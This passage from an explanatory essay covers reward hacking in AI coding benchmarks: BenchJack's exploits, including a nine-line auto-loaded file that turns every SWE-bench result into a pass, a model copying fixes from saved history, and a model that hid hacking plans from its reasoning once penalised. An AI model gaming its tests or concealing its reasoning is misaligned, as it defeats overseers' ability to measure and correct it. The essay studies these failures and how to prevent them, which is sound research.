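The researchers ran BenchJack on ten widely used benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and it reported 219 distinct flaws. Its exploits got close to full marks on nine of the ten. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs, the exploit was a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every reported result to a pass. Beigi and colleagues had left a similar loophole in their coding tests, and their model learned to use it through training.

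Real models have exploited such flaws. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fixes from the software's saved history.

The researchers then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, almost none of the original exploits worked. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it found new exploits. The repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, further rounds of attack and repair brought the share from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, reached zero within three rounds.

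Zero means only that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit. A stronger attacker might still find one. The coding tool Claude Code powered both the attacker and the repairer, so they may have missed the same flaws. The researchers audited benchmarks, not training tasks, but developers often build coding tasks for training in a similar way. A flaw in a training task would do more harm because training would reinforce exploiting it.

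### Patches and changes to the rule

In some of the six benchmarks that resisted repair, the agent being tested could change the environment in which it was scored, so blocking changes to one file left it free to change another. Wang and colleagues call the flaws in these six "design choices to be undone" and recommend running the agent and the scoring program separately. Similarly, if a school removes film appreciation from the catalogue but keeps ranking students by GPA, students will look for the next most lenient course. The model in SocioHack also kept finding loopholes after each new rule.

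Changing the aggregation rule affects many loopholes at once. Under percentile rank, an A that everyone gets doesn't place a student above their classmates, whether the course is nutrition or film appreciation, so nobody has to identify the lenient courses first. With Ng, Harada and Russell's potentials, the extra reward likewise cancels out over every loop, including those the designer never thought of.

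But a new rule can also create new loopholes. Percentile rank gives students a reason to look for weaker classmates, and scoring solutions by their weakest step led a model to write "Thank you." Patches are the better choice when the flaws are few and unrelated, as they seem to have been on OSWorld. They also leave the rest of the scoring unchanged, so they are less likely to create a problem elsewhere. When one feature of the scoring makes nearly every task exploitable, patching mostly delays the next exploit.

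### Starting again

AI developers can test a new rule on identical copies of a model, as Beigi and colleagues did, but Harvard can't put the same students through college once under GPA and again under percentile rank.

A developer can also store every attempt and have people or other models look for exploits. Harvard's records will show each student's courses and grades, but not why the student chose those courses. Inspection is risky, though, if the results are used in training. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for reasoning openly about hacks, it learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning and often kept hacking.

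Finally, a developer who discovers a loophole can discard the model, fix the scoring and start again from a copy saved before the hacking began. Further training on the corrected tests may not be enough, since Beigi and colleagues' model soon went back to hacking when the flawed tests returned. Starting again can be very expensive for a large model, and somebody has to notice the problem first. But the faulty model need not reach users, whereas a student who avoided mathematics for four years because of a ranking formula has already graduated without it.
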